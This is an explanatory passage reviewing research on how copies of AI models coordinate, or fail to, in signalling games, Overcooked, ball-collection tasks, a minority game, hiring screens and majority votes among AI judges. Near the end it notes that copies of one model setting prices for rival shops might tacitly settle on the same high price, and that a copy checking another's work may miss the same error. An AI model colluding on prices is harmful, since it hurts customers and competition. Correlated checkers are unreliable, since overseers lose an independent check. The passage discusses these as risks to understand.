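In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned the lamp on to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better, but it still used the lamp. When the researchers told the models that they were playing with an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent. But it then turned the lamp on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. Alphabetical codes can fail too, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

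Hayler and colleagues also used a version of the lever game in which one lever had a reward of 1.01 and another was marked with a big red arrow. When models wrote programs to play it, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Players can coordinate using either rule, but they fail if one chooses the arrow and the other chooses the higher reward.

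A short instruction helped in the game with the lamp. Models consistently removed the wall when told to avoid any signal they could replace with an equivalent one and any assignment of roles they could reverse. However, the instruction made them too cautious in games where partners could have developed a code as they played.

Agents that can test their programs before playing do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had newer models write and revise programs for cooperative games. On one kitchen layout in the cooking game Overcooked V2, programs by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 points with the partner they were written with and 191 with partners from separate runs. Agents trained by self-play fell from 172 to 36, and those trained with other-play fell from 149 to 47. Some programs took on complementary roles or formed conventions during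 play. They also worked with programs by other models, so their success did not depend on both partners being copies.

Giving copies of a model different role names is not always enough for them to coordinate. Yuan and colleagues had two copies collect balls, and neither got a ball if both reached for the same one. At temperature 0, the copies never finished the task, even when one was called "Leader" and the other "Follower". The names distinguished the copies but did not determine which ball each should take.

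Asking each copy to predict its partner's choice helped only partly. When the copies needed to choose different balls, their predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time. The researchers then told each copy to figure out from the scene how to divide the work and take the part that belonged to its role. Across tasks that required matching, dividing the work or both, the success rate rose from 71.1 percent with prediction to 99.6 percent with this instruction.

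### The costs of shared habits

Shared habits can send many agents to the same resource, as with the five identical servers. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this using a *minority game*, in which 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each round, agents on the less crowded side gain a point and the others lose one. At best, five agents win and six lose, for an average of −0.09 points per agent. If all 11 choose by coin toss, the average is −0.25.

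Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, about the same as tossing coins. Eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, at −0.40. A single Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents earned 0.11 points more per round than the others, but six Pro agents earned 0.33 less than the five Flash-Lite agents playing with them. This was a small pilot with one to three runs per setting, so the single agent's lead could be due to chance.

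Giving each of the six Pro agents a private random number made their choices less alike but did not restore their advantage. The agents rarely based their choices on the number.

Copies can also make the same mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can read either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. If both read CVs, a good applicant with an unimpressive CV is rejected twice, and 69 percent of the people hired are highly productive. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, that applicant gets a second chance, and the share of highly productive hires rises to 73 percent.

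The same problem affects votes among AI judges. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4 percent of the time. If they are copies that always give the same verdict, the vote is right only 70 percent of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond a single verdict.

Sometimes agents should not coordinate. If competing shops let copies of one model set their prices, the copies might settle on the same high price without exchanging a message. Ballestero and colleagues quote a US Department of Justice official who wants companies to ask whether their AI tools help them coordinate with competitors. Agents should also be independent when one checks another's work, because a copy may miss the same error. Using a different model as the checker should help, but only partly. In Ballestero and colleagues'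 experiment, when agents were supposed to differ, different models agreed much less often than copies but still twice as often as people.
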